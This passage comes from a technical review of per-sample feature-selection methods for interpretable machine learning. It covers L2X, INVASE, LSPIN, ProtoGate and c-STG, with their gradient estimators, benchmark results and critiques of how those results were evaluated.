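Taking the k largest values has no usable gradient either, so Xie and Ermon replace it with k rounds of softmax. After each round, they lower every feature's score according to the share it received, so that the next round favors the others. The mask is the sum of the k softmax outputs. They prove that at temperatures of 1 and above, a feature with a larger noisy score never gets a smaller gate. At temperatures below 1, the order can flip.

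When Xie and Ermon prevented repeated draws, with no other change to the method, the ten selected words reproduced the film-review model's prediction in 91.7% of cases, compared with 90.7% for L2X. When the task was to select one sentence, the score rose from 82.9% to 83.2%. A single draw cannot repeat itself, so this smaller gain must have another cause, perhaps the temperature, which they tuned for each task. Preventing repeats looks worthwhile, but the improvement is small.

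Xie and Ermon also show a six-word review, "read the book forget the movie", for which the explainer could have kept every word. L2X dropped some of them, and the film model's confidence in its prediction fell from 0.93 to 0.52. If all six words had equal scores, ten independent draws would miss at least one word 73% of the time. In this test, though, both methods kept the highest-scoring words instead of drawing at random, so repeated draws of the same word could have caused the omission only indirectly, by distorting the scores that the gating network learned.

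### INVASE's three networks

The other way to limit the mask is to charge for it. Yoon and colleagues look for the selection rule S that minimizes

E[ KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x_S(x)) ) + λ · |S(x)| ]

where |S(x)| is the number of features kept for sample x. The number of kept features can therefore vary by sample.

The gating network outputs one probability pᵢ per feature, and a separate coin flip with that probability decides each gate. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mask (1, 1, 0) comes up with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. In general, a mask s has probability

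π(s) = Π pᵢ^(sᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − sᵢ)

The network describes a distribution over all 2^d masks with only d numbers, but this makes the gates independent of one another for a given sample.

The prediction network receives the masked sample, with a special marker in place of each removed feature, and also the mask itself. A third network, the baseline, receives every feature. Both output label probabilities. Each sampled mask then has a cost:

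R(s) = (cross-entropy of the prediction network) − (cross-entropy of the baseline) + λ · (number of features kept)

The difference between the two cross-entropies estimates the KL divergence in the objective. Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, a dissertation with a chapter on INVASE, gives the training arrangement, which comes to these steps:

1. Take a batch of samples with their labels.
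2. Run the gating network and flip the coins to get one mask per sample.
3. Run the prediction network on the masked samples and the baseline on the complete ones.
4. Update each of these two networks by ordinary gradient descent on its own cross-entropy.
5. Compute R(s) for each sample and use it to update the gating network.

### The score-function gradient

Step 5 needs the slope of the average cost, Σ π(s)R(s), with respect to the gating network's weights θ. The coin flips block the direct route from the loss back to the gates. INVASE gets around them with a formula known as the score-function gradient, or REINFORCE, which comes from reinforcement learning:

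1. R(s) does not contain θ once the mask is fixed, so the slope of the sum is Σ R(s) ∇π(s).
2. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log π(s) = ∇π(s)/π(s), so ∇π(s) = π(s) ∇log π(s).
3. The slope is therefore Σ π(s) R(s) ∇log π(s), which is the average of R(s) ∇log π(s) over masks drawn from π.

A single sampled mask gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average, without the need to sum 2^d terms. If each pᵢ is the sigmoid of a score aᵢ, the derivative of log π(s) with respect to aᵢ is sᵢ − pᵢ, so the estimate for gate i is R(s) × (sᵢ − pᵢ). When R(s) is high, the update makes the open gates less likely to open next time and the closed ones more likely.

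Suppose a gate keeps its feature with probability p = sigmoid(a) = 0.5, and the cost is 1 if it keeps the feature and 3 if it doesn't. The average cost is 3 − 2p, and its true slope with respect to a is −2 × p × (1 − p) = −0.5. A draw that keeps the feature gives the estimate 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which has the wrong sign. A draw that removes it gives 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. The two estimates average to the true slope, but each is off by 1.

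If we subtract 2 from both costs, keeping the feature gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 and removing it gives 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, so every draw gives the exact slope. Subtracting a number b never changes the average, as long as b does not depend on the mask. The subtracted term averages b × Σ π(s) ∇log π(s) = b × ∇Σ π(s), which is zero because the probabilities of all the masks add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

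The baseline network's cross-entropy meets that requirement because the baseline always receives the complete sample. It therefore stabilizes the gating network's training without changing the optimum, which supports Jethani and colleagues' interpretation of the formula.

The benefit of subtracting a baseline is easiest to see with a mislabelled patient. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01 even with all the features, the cross-entropy is about 4.6 (with natural logarithms) under almost any mask. Without a baseline, this large loss would cause large updates to every gate, even though the choice of features didn't cause the loss. Subtracting the baseline brings the loss close to zero.

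Much of the noise remains because all the gates share one number, R(s). With 100 features, each gate's update also depends on the random draws of the other 99 gates, and the baseline cannot remove the noise from those draws.

### Results in INVASE's paper

Yoon and colleagues tested INVASE on six artificial datasets, each with 10,000 training and 10,000 test samples. Each sample has 11 independent, normally distributed features, and the probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + e^γ). In Syn1, γ is x1 · x2. Syn2 uses the squares of four features, and Syn3 uses a less regular mix of four others. In Syn4 to Syn6, the sign of x11, the switch feature, decides which of two of these formulas applies. A second round of tests added 89 noise features.

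Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate (the share of relevant features that the method selected), then the false discovery rate (the share of selected features that are irrelevant), both in percent. Peng and colleagues took these figures from the INVASE paper for their own comparison.

| Dataset | Relevant features per sample | INVASE, 11 features | L2X, 11 features | INVASE, 100 features | L2X, 100 features |
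|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 6.1 / 93.9 |
| Syn2 | 4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 81.4 / 18.6 |
| Syn3 | 4 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 100 / 0 | 57.7 / 42.3 |
| Syn4 | 3 or 5 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 66.3 / 40.5 | 48.5 / 46.5 |
| Syn5 | 3 or 5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 73.2 / 23.7 | 35.4 / 60.8 |
| Syn6 | 5 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 90.5 / 15.4 | 66.3 / 33.7 |

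INVASE matches or beats L2X on every dataset. Part of its lead on Syn4 and Syn5 comes from L2X's fixed k. Half the samples in those datasets have three relevant features and half have five. A method that always selects five must include two irrelevant features in every sample that has only three relevant ones, so its overall false discovery rate cannot fall below 20%. Always selecting three would miss two relevant features in each of the other samples.

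INVASE's lead over L2X also depends on how well each method trained. Ellinson and colleagues ran both again on the 11-feature datasets, 20 times each. INVASE's scores were broadly similar to the published ones, except that its true positive rate on Syn4 fell from 99.8% to 90%. L2X did far worse than in INVASE's paper, finding 30% of the relevant features on Syn1 instead of all of them. With a million training samples instead of 10,000, L2X found all the relevant features on Syn1 and Syn2, and slightly outscored INVASE on Syn6, 91% to 90%. L2X seems to need much more data, which weakens any ranking based on one sample size.

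### Choosing k or λ

| | L2X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets | k, the same for every sample | λ, and the number of features then varies |
| Mask during training | soft values between 0 and 1 | exact zeros and ones |
| Estimated slope | biased, with lower variance | right on average, with higher variance |
| Run time on the same 10,000 training samples | 3 seconds | 78 minutes 52 seconds |

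k is easy to understand. A doctor who has time to check five features can ask for five. But k says nothing about how many features a prediction needs, and the user usually has to guess.

λ has no such plain meaning, and it is hard to tune. The usual way is to try several values and keep the one with the best predictions on held-out data. Ellinson and colleagues did this for INVASE on the 100-feature datasets and arrived at λ = 1.2. At that value, INVASE's score for finding the right features on Syn1 was 0 out of 100. At λ = 0.6 it was 100. Someone with real data, who has no answer key, would have chosen 1.2. On the 11-feature datasets the value with the best predictions was also a poor choice for selecting features.

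The same λ may impose a different penalty in the code than in the formula. With λ = 0.1 per feature, selecting both of a Syn1 sample's relevant features adds a penalty of 0.2. Together they lower the cross-entropy by more than that only if the product x1 · x2 is above about 1.42 or below −1.42, which is true of roughly one sample in eight. The objective as written should select no features for the rest. Yet in Ellinson and colleagues' runs at λ = 0.1, INVASE selected exactly the right two features in every sample. The code probably scales the penalty down, for example by averaging it over all the features, so a λ from one implementation can't be assumed to suit another.

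L2X's gradient estimates are biased because training lowers the loss for soft masks, while the explanation uses whole features. Xie and Ermon describe the temperature as a trade-off, in which a higher value reduces the variance but may lead the networks to optimize something far from the true objective. INVASE trains only on masks that fully include or exclude each feature. Its gradient estimate is unbiased for its current prediction network, but noisy. Chen and colleagues considered the score-function gradient for L2X but chose Gumbel-softmax because it tends to have lower variance.

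That noise is one reason for INVASE's 79-minute run time, which Ellinson and colleagues blame on the score-function method. The number of epochs (passes through the training data) also matters. They ran INVASE for 10,000 epochs in batches of 1,000, or 100,000 updates, and each epoch took about half a second. REAL-X, another method with a gating network, ran for 500 epochs with the same batch size and layer widths and took 76 seconds. At 500 epochs, INVASE would have taken about four minutes. So the number of epochs accounts for a factor of 20 in the 62-fold gap, and the time per epoch accounts for a factor of three. A noisy slope needs more steps to average out, but some of the 79 minutes may come from running more epochs than INVASE needed.

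Training time matters less when the user has many samples to explain, because both methods need only one pass through the gating network for each new sample. It matters more during tuning, where trying ten values of λ at 79 minutes each takes about 13 hours.

### Gates that depend on one another

INVASE samples each gate independently. Suppose two genes always have the same value, so that one of them is enough, and the gating network gives each a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the draws then keep both genes, which is redundant, and another quarter keep neither, which loses the information they share. The network can learn to avoid both outcomes by pushing one probability to 1 and the other to 0, but they keep occurring until it does.

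Peng and colleagues let the gates influence one another by making the noise correlated. They use a Gaussian copula, which is a way to link random numbers without changing how each behaves by itself:

1. Draw a vector of normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation matrix.
2. Turn each into a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 with the normal distribution function.
3. Set gate i to the sigmoid of (log(uᵢ/(1 − uᵢ)) + αᵢ)/t, where αᵢ is the gating network's score and t a temperature.

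Each gate still opens with the probability implied by its own score, and the correlations affect only which gates open together. The gating network also outputs the correlation matrix, so the correlations can differ from sample to sample. Because the sigmoid is differentiable, this method trains without the score-function gradient and still lets the number of features vary.

The clearest test used 100 features, with neighboring features correlated. On Syn4, the copula version found 92% of the relevant features, compared with 62.5% for INVASE and 48.5% for the same method without the copula. Its false discovery rate was still 42%, compared with 87% for INVASE. With 11 independent features, the copula version found more of the relevant features than INVASE on Syn5 and Syn6 but fewer on Syn2 (86.4%, compared with 100%).

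The computation for the correlation matrix grows with the cube of the number of features, so 20,000 genes would take on the order of 10^13 operations per sample. Peng and colleagues suggest sorting the features into correlated groups and linking the gates only within each group. The next section covers gates made from clipped Gaussian noise, which require less computation. These gates are independent and train by ordinary gradient descent.

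## Training the gates and the predictor as one sparse model

LSPIN (Locally Sparse Interpretable Network), by Yang and colleagues, has only a gating network and a prediction network, which learn together from the real labels. By contrast, L2X needs an already trained model to explain, and INVASE trains a third network, a baseline that uses every feature. Yang and colleagues designed LSPIN for data with few samples and many features, such as a colon cancer dataset with 62 samples and 2,000 genes.

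They argue that a baseline that reads every feature will overfit data like that. In INVASE, this would make training noisier, because a baseline that has memorized the training labels has a cross-entropy near zero, and subtracting a value near zero removes almost no noise.

### Gates made from clipped noise

For each feature of a sample **x**, the gating network outputs a number μ(**x**) between −1 and 1. During training, the gate for that feature is

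z = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ(**x**) + ε))

where ε is fresh noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If μ is 0.2 and the noise comes out at −0.3, the gate is 0.4. Noise of −0.9 would give −0.2, which the formula clips to 0, and noise of 0.5 would give 1.2, which it clips to 1.

The gate is open, meaning above zero, whenever ε is greater than −(μ + 0.5). With σ = 0.5, the value Yang and colleagues use in nearly all their experiments, the probabilities are:

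| μ | Open at all | Partly open | Fully open | Gate without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1 |

When a gate is partly open, raising μ by 0.01 raises the gate by 0.01, so the gradient of the prediction loss can reach the gating network. When the formula clips the gate, that gradient is zero. The gradient is nonzero in about two-thirds of random draws at μ = 0, and in about one-sixth at μ = −1 or 1. Each gate gets its own gradient, whereas in INVASE all the gates of a sample share one noisy loss value. Unlike L2X's Gumbel-softmax gates, these gates can also be exactly 0 or 1.

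The noise also lets a feature with μ = −1 through in 16% of draws, so the prediction network can still learn later in training that a rejected feature is useful. Yang and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it has a drawback when there are many features. If a sample has 5,000 features and every μ is at −1, the lowest value possible, about 790 gates still open in each draw, and the open gates have an average value of about 0.26. The prediction network therefore trains on much noisier inputs than it receives after training, when all those gates are shut.

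### The loss and the expected number of open gates

For sample *i*, the training loss is the average over the noise of

L(f(**x**ᵢ ⊙ **z**ᵢ), yᵢ) + λ₁ · (number of open gates) + λ₂ · Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ‖**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ‖²

L is the prediction loss, such as cross-entropy, and f is the prediction network. The λ₁ term is the sparsity penalty, and the λ₂ term compares the sample's gates with those of other samples.

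A count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful slope. Its average over the noise is smooth, however, and has an exact formula:

1. A gate is open when ε > −(μ + 0.5).
2. For normal noise, this has probability Φ((μ + 0.5)/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function.
3. In terms of the error function erf, which most numerical software includes, the same probability is ½ − ½ erf(−(μ + 0.5)/(√2 σ)).
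4. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities over all the features.

For three features with μ values of 1, 0 and −1, the expected number of open gates is 0.999 + 0.84 + 0.16, or about 2. With λ₁ = 0.1, the penalty for this sample is 0.2. INVASE can only count the gates that open in one draw.

The formula also shows why σ is set to 0.5. At the start of training every μ is close to 0, where the penalty's slope is e^(−1/(8σ²)) / (σ√(2π)). This slope is 0.22 for σ = 0.25, 0.48 for σ = 0.5 and 0.35 for σ = 1, and it is largest at exactly σ = 0.5. Yang and colleagues choose this value because a gate closes only if the penalty's gradient outweighs the opposing gradient of the prediction loss.

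At μ = 1 the slope is only 0.009. If the gating network fully opens a gate by mistake early in training, the penalty hardly moves it, so closing it again depends mostly on the prediction loss.

### The stability term

Two nearly identical patients could get quite different masks, which would make either list of features hard to trust. The λ₂ term penalizes such differences. Kᵢⱼ measures how similar two samples are, for example with a function that is near 1 for close neighbors and near 0 for distant pairs. If two patients have masks (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the masks differ in two entries, so the squared distance is 2. With λ₂ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 if Kᵢⱼ is 0.9 and 0.002 if Kᵢⱼ is 0.01. During training, this term is estimated from the sampled gates.

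The term should help with interchangeable features. If two genes always have the same value, it pushes the network toward using the same one for similar patients.

This penalty works against switch features, though. In the café example, a day at 19 °C and a day at 21 °C have nearly the same feature values but need different masks, and the term penalizes the difference between those masks. The user controls how sharply the masks may change by choosing K and λ₂.

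Yang and colleagues used the term in only two experiments, on handwritten digits and marker genes, so most of LSPIN's published results rely on the sparsity penalty alone. In the marker-gene experiment, they reversed the term. For the digits, they trained for 200 epochs before turning it on, because this made training steadier.

### Training and prediction

Each training step draws fresh noise for a batch of samples, computes the loss and updates both networks together by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues trained LSPIN and INVASE with the same layer sizes for 3,000 epochs each and compared their running times. As the training set grew from 200 to 1,800 samples, INVASE's running time rose rapidly, while LSPIN's did not.

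At test time the noise is removed and the gate is max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ)), so the same patient always gets the same mask. Features with μ ≤ −0.5 are dropped, and those with μ ≥ 0.5 enter at full value. Removing the noise changes how some gates behave. For example, a feature with μ = −0.6 was open in 42% of training draws but is always shut at test time. A μ between −0.5 and 0.5 leaves the gate partly open (a soft gate), but this happened to at most 3.5% of the gates in the artificial datasets for which Yang and colleagues give figures.

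### LLSPIN, the linear version

In LLSPIN the prediction network is linear. It has one weight per feature, the same for every sample, and only the gates differ:

prediction = bias + Σ (weight × gate × feature value)

The café's toy prediction network was of this kind. The complete model is not linear, because a neural network computes the gates from each sample.

Yang and colleagues give an example with five features and two groups of samples. In group 1 the label is −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃, and in group 2 it is −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅. The model doesn't receive the group as an input, but group 1's feature values scatter around 1 and group 2's around −1, so the gating network can infer the group from them. The shared weights (−2, 1, −0.5, 1, −2) fit both groups if the gates are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) in group 1 and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) in group 2. For a group 1 sample (1.2, 0.8, 1, 0.9, 1.1), the label is −2.4 +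 0.8 − 0.5 = −2.1. With all five gates open, the same weights would give −3.4.

With ten training samples, LLSPIN learned the right gates and weights, while the Lasso, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and an ordinary neural network did not learn the rule. With six, LLSPIN missed one feature in group 2.

The example suits LLSPIN because no feature needs a different weight in each group. Yang and colleagues also tested a version where x₃ has a weight of −0.5 in group 1 and +0.5 in group 2. LLSPIN can't represent this rule, because a gate between 0 and 1 can shrink a weight but can't change its sign. They switched to LSPIN with a nonlinear prediction network, trained it on 480 samples and recovered exactly the right features.

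On six real datasets with 49 to 721 training samples, LLSPIN beat LSPIN every time and also beat the Lasso. On the colon data, LLSPIN reached 83.9% accuracy against LSPIN's 71.5%, though each run had only 13 test samples. Yang and colleagues were surprised by the result and suggest that LLSPIN's linear predictor has less room to overfit.

Sparse gates limit what the prediction network receives, but they don't limit the number of weights in the gating network, so it still has room to overfit. For a dataset with 4,862 features and 379 training samples, Yang and colleagues used a gating network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, which has about 4.9 million weights. On a blood-cell dataset with 2,000 genes, their model selected more than 200 genes for 8.6% of the training cells, which they take as a sign that it may be overfitting on those cells.

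### Artificial data with fewer than 2,000 samples

Yang and colleagues reused the rules behind INVASE's switch-feature datasets but used only 2,000 samples in total, compared with 10,000 for training alone in the original. They scored the selected features with F1, which is 1 when a method selects exactly the relevant features and falls with each one it misses or wrongly includes. The table shows the 11-feature dataset that follows the Syn4 rule and a harder one with 50 features, of which two matter for each sample. The figures for XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, come from Yang and colleagues' 2022 conference slides.

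| Method | F1, 11 features | Accuracy | F1, 50 features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPIN | 0.98 | 94.0% | 0.96 | 98% |
| LLSPIN | 0.33 | 80.5% | 0.95 | 90% |
| REAL-X | 0.83 | 85.0% | 0.85 | 90% |
| L2X | 0.80 | 88.0% | 0.50 | 92% |
| INVASE | 0.54 | 89.0% | 0.67 | 94% |
| XGBoost | 0.53 | 93.0% | 0.08 | 96% |

On this evidence, LSPIN's gates improve feature selection more than prediction. LSPIN is far better at finding the features than XGBoost, whose F1 scores are exactly what a method would get by keeping every feature. LSPIN's lead in accuracy is only two samples on the test set of 200 and one on the test set of 50.

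On the 11-feature data, LLSPIN's gates were open for only about one feature per sample, although three or five matter, yet a linear formula on that one feature was right 80.5% of the time. The pattern of open gates may have leaked part of the answer.

### Handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues' main test of interpretability used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They treated each image as a row of 784 numbers, ignoring which pixels are neighbors, and tuned every method to use about ten pixels per image.

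The stability score is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the image between an image and its close neighbors, averaged over all images. Lower scores mean more stable explanations. Diversity measures how little the selected pixels overlap between different digits, with 100 meaning no overlap.

| Method | Accuracy | Median pixels | Stability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
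| LSPIN without the stability term | 98.5% | 7 | 0.256 | 99.8 |
| LSPIN with it (λ₂ = 0.1) | 98.3% | 6 | 0.065 | 99.4 |
| LLSPIN without it | 98.3% | 7 | 0.294 | 99.1 |
| LLSPIN with it | 98.2% | 6 | 0.098 | 99.1 |
| REAL-X | 97.0% | 10 | 0.415 | 80.6 |
| L2X | 89.1% | 8 | 0.268 | 94.8 |
| INVASE | 85.1% | 11 | 0.162 | 13.4 |

The stability term cut the score to a quarter of its value for LSPIN and a third for LLSPIN, while lowering accuracy by less than 0.2 points. It also reduced LSPIN's faithfulness, the correlation between a pixel's importance and the damage from removing it, from 0.987 to 0.917.

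Without the term, INVASE was more stable than LSPIN because it used much the same pixels for every digit, as its low diversity shows. A mask that never changes would have a perfect stability score of 0, so stability means little unless diversity is also high.

The model reached about 98% accuracy with six or seven pixels per image, close to the 98.9% of a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) that uses every pixel. It used between five and nine pixels for most images and never 20 or more. Across the whole dataset, it used 165 different pixels.

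Yang and colleagues also ran k-means, a clustering method that uses no labels, on the masked images. Its accuracy was over 96%, compared with about 55% on full images. They see this as proof that the selected pixels are useful to other models. But the gating network learned from the labels, and k-means can group images by which pixels are zero as easily as by how bright the rest are. The higher accuracy could therefore come from useful pixels or from masks that reveal the label.

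Trained on only 6,000 images, LLSPIN reached 94.8% accuracy using a median of ten pixels per image, compared with 94.2% for an ordinary network using all 784. The gain in accuracy is slight, but each LLSPIN prediction is a sum of about ten terms that a person can read.

### Breast-cancer survival

For survival analysis, Yang and colleagues put their gates in front of a Cox model, which gives each patient a risk score and assumes that the patient's rate of dying at any moment is a shared baseline rate multiplied by e^score. In the linear version, the score is the sum of weight × gate × feature value over all features, so the full explanation of the score for a patient with two open gates is two numbers, one for each selected feature.

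The data came from SEER, a US cancer registry, and covered 538,315 women who had surgery for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. Each record had 55 features. The measure was the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing scores 0.5.

The gated models did better than the best existing methods with only a few features, and about as well with more than 28. The linear version selected age and tumor size for 57.2% of patients, and only the ratio of affected lymph nodes for 1.2%. It used nine features across all patients.

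The sparsity figures for this experiment are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report a median of three features per patient, but their breakdown has 95% of patients with fewer than three.

The study shows that the gates work in a Cox model and that patients get different short lists of features. It doesn't test the claim about small datasets, since each model trained on about 51,000 patients with 55 features. No one knows the true list for any patient, so the 1.2% could be a real subgroup or an artifact of training.

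### Marker genes and neuron types

Biologists often recognize a cell type by a marker gene that is active mainly in that type. Yang and colleagues took two types of brain cells, microglia (marker *ITGAM*) and oligodendrocyte precursor cells (marker *PDGFRA*). They mixed the two markers with 100 other genes and tested whether the gates would keep the right marker for each cell.

Here they raised σ to 1 and reversed the stability term to λ₂ Σⱼ (1 − Kᵢⱼ)(−‖**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ‖²), which lowers the loss when dissimilar cells have different masks. LLSPIN classified 99% of the cells correctly and had an F1 of 0.995 for the selected genes. REAL-X scored 0.50, INVASE and L2X 0.49, and TabNet, a neural network that selects features in several steps, 0.28.

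The comparison favored LLSPIN, because its reversed term rewards it for using different genes in different cells, which the answer key also requires. The other methods had no such term. One marker is enough to tell two cell types apart, since a cell without *ITGAM* activity must be of the other type. A method that keeps *ITGAM* for every cell therefore always has a sufficient subset, but its F1 is exactly 0.5 because the answer key counts that gene as wrong for half the cells. The three scores near 0.5 are consistent with this. The experiment shows that a user who wants a separate marker for each type can build that preference into the loss.

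*Neuronal Cell Type Classification using Deep Learning* (Ophir, Shefi and Lindenbaum, 2023) applied LSPIN to electrical recordings from mouse neurons. Each cell had 41 features, such as the width of its voltage spikes, and belonged to one of five types. Trained on 1,105 cells with λ₂ = 0, LSPIN classified 91.6% of 277 test cells correctly, compared with 85.0% for XGBoost and 82.4% for a random forest. LSPIN's lead in accuracy was clearer here than on the artificial data. Lindenbaum is also one of LSPIN's inventors, so the study is not an independent check.

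### ProtoGate's two stages

Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2024) noticed that the Lasso and plain neural networks often beat per-sample methods on small biomedical datasets. They suspected that methods like LSPIN miss features that matter for every sample, and built a gating network for *ProtoGate* that selects features globally before selecting them locally.

The global stage is a penalty on the absolute size of the weights in the gating network's first layer, like the Lasso's. If all the weights leading out of one input shrink to zero, the gating network ignores that feature for every sample. The later layers then output one μ per feature, and the gates are again clipped Gaussians with a penalty for each open gate. The global stage is "soft" because a feature that the first layer drops can still get an open gate later, in which case its value reaches the predictor but doesn't affect the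 mask.

ProtoGate's predictor has no weights to train. It masks every training sample, masks the new sample with its own gates, finds the K training samples closest to it and takes a majority vote of their labels. During training, the loss is K minus the expected number of those neighbors with the correct label. If K is 3 and two neighbors match, the loss is 1. Finding the nearest neighbors requires sorting, which has no useful gradient, so ProtoGate uses a smooth approximation during training and ordinary sorting afterwards.

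Jiang and colleagues argue that such a predictor can't adapt to bad masks because it has no trainable parameters. That removes one route for leakage, but the gating network can still bring samples of one class together through the masks alone. Suppose two patients both have the values (3, 5), and their masks are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After masking, their values are (3, 0) and (0, 5), which are about 5.8 apart only because the masks differ.

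They compared 17 methods on seven datasets with 62 to 197 samples and 2,000 to 5,966 features, averaging 25 runs on each. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best, and the accuracies on two of the datasets:

| Method | Average rank | Colon | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoGate | 2.0 | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary neural network | 3.9 | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Lasso | 5.0 | 79.4% | 91.9% |
| REAL-X | 5.9 | 76.8% | 90.8% |
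| LSPIN | 8.3 | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| LLSPIN | 9.0 | 79.4% | 81.7% |

ProtoGate ranked first on three of the seven datasets and never below third. It won by 0.4 to 2.7 points, but results varied by 6 to 10 points from run to run, so its consistent ranking is stronger evidence than any single win.

LSPIN does worse in Jiang and colleagues' comparison than in the one by its inventors, Yang and colleagues. On the toxicity data, Yang and colleagues report 92.6% for LLSPIN and 62.6% for an ordinary network, while Jiang and colleagues report 81.7% and 94.5%. Jiang and colleagues average the accuracy over the classes, but that can't explain a 32-point gap for the ordinary network. Differences in training and tuning are a more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues also point out that Yang and colleagues chose settings for this dataset and the colon data without a separate validation set, which tends to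 inflate the results of every method in the table. The later numbers seem a more reliable guide to how LSPIN compares with a well-tuned alternative.

Jiang and colleagues tested ProtoGate's two stages by training it with one of them switched off. Local selection alone was 1 to 5 points less accurate than both together on every dataset, and global selection alone was worse still on most of them. On the toxicity data, accuracy was 70.3% with global selection alone, 87.4% with local selection alone and 92.3% with both. On the colon data, most of the selected features had passed the global stage, while on one of the breast-cancer datasets the local gates restored more features that the global stage had dropped.

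### Gates that depend on context

In LSPIN every feature can influence every gate, so it is hard to say why a patient got a particular mask. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) lets only a few designated variables control the gates. In its method, c-STG, a network takes these context variables, such as age and sex, as input and outputs one μ per feature. The prediction network receives the other features after gating, but not the context. If the context is age and sex, all 60-year-old men get the same mask, and one can plot each gate against age. The method sits between LSPIN and *GRAFT*, whose gates are the same for all patients.

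Sristi and colleagues prove that the best possible c-STG model is at least as good as the best model with global gates, because a network can ignore the context and output a constant mask. The theorem does not guarantee that training on a few hundred samples will find a c-STG model that good.

A second version, weighted c-STG, also outputs a context-dependent weight for each feature. These weights help on an artificial dataset with 25 features, where the label depends on 0.5x₁ + x₂ in context 0 and on x₁ + 0.5x₂ in context 1. Two further contexts use x₃ and x₄ in the same way. Contexts 0 and 1 need the same mask, so the prediction network in plain c-STG can't distinguish them and has to compromise between the two formulas. Both versions selected exactly two features, but R², the share of the label's variation that a model explains, was 0.87 for plain c-STG and 0.996 for weighted c-STG. Global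 gates reached 0.35 and INVASE reached 0.46.

The weights can also be negative, which avoids LLSPIN's problem with signs. On house price data with location as the context, weighted c-STG gave a nearby subway station a positive effect in the city center and a negative one on the outskirts. Its R² was 0.53, compared with 0.22 for global gates that had location as an extra feature.

The other results are closer. In distinguishing rotated 4s from 9s, with the angle as context, c-STG reached 98.7% accuracy using 247 pixels per image, and global gates reached 98.6% using 585. However, global gates that received the angle as an ordinary feature reached 98.3% with only 149 pixels. On a heart-disease dataset, weighted c-STG reached 89.2%, compared with 87.9% for global gates with age and sex included, and each figure varied by nearly two points across the five test splits. The gates are more informative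 than that margin. The cholesterol gate opened at around age 50 in men and after 70 in women, which Sristi and colleagues link to the protective effect of estrogen.

In one neuroscience example, earlier researchers had trained 7,866 separate classifiers, one per neuron and time window, to find when the activity of 342 neurons reveals whether a mouse has managed to grab a food pellet. A single weighted c-STG model with time as the context also found that the outcome can be read from the activity starting two seconds after the opening tone, and that about 12% of the neurons carry information about it.

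The design assumes that the context alone doesn't predict the label. Age does predict heart disease, and because the mask and weights depend on age, the prediction network could recover some information about age from them.

### Gates as masking in an autoencoder

*Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (Naor and Lindenbaum, 2025) uses the same gates in an autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses a sample into a short code and a decoder network that reconstructs the sample from the code. It needs no labels, so it can learn from the many unlabelled samples that often accompany a few labelled ones. Autoencoders are commonly trained to reconstruct features that have been hidden at random. Naor and Lindenbaum replace the random hiding with a gating network that picks a mask for each sample.

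Naor and Lindenbaum's model, TANDEM, has two encoders, an ordinary neural network and a set of soft decision trees, each with its own gates (σ = 0.5). Both feed the same decoder. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors and two terms that keep the encoders in agreement. It doesn't penalize open gates, so it doesn't push the masks to be small, and Naor and Lindenbaum present the masks as a way of transforming the data, not as explanations. After this stage, they discard the trees, freeze the gating network, and train a small predictor on top of the neural encoder with the labelled samples.

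With 400 labels per dataset, TANDEM averaged 71.2% accuracy over 19 classification datasets, compared with 67.3% for CatBoost, another method based on decision trees. Removing TANDEM's gates lowered its accuracy to 69.7% and, on 13 datasets with numerical labels, raised its average squared error from 0.32 to 0.54. In an autoencoder without the tree encoder, leaving only the neural one, adding gates raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.4% but also raised squared error from 0.36 to 0.66.

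## How per-sample selection differs from the Lasso and other global methods

The Lasso predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the same features for every sample, while LSPIN predicts with a neural network and selects features for each sample separately. When LSPIN beats the Lasso, either difference could be the reason. Comparing LSPIN with methods that use a neural network or decision trees but select one set of features for all samples shows how much per-sample selection adds.

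### How the Lasso sets weights to exactly zero

The Lasso fits a linear model by minimizing

(1/N) Σᵢ (**w** · **x**ᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where N is the number of samples and **w** · **x**ᵢ is the weighted sum for sample *i*. The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights and multiplies them by λ. A feature with a weight of 0 drops out of the model for every sample.

A penalty on the number of nonzero weights would match the goal more directly, but a solver would have to compare a huge number of subsets, which *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) describes as intractable. The Lasso penalizes absolute values instead, which keeps the loss convex. Any local minimum is then a global minimum, and standard solvers can find it. The loss of a gating network is not convex, so two training runs can settle on different masks.

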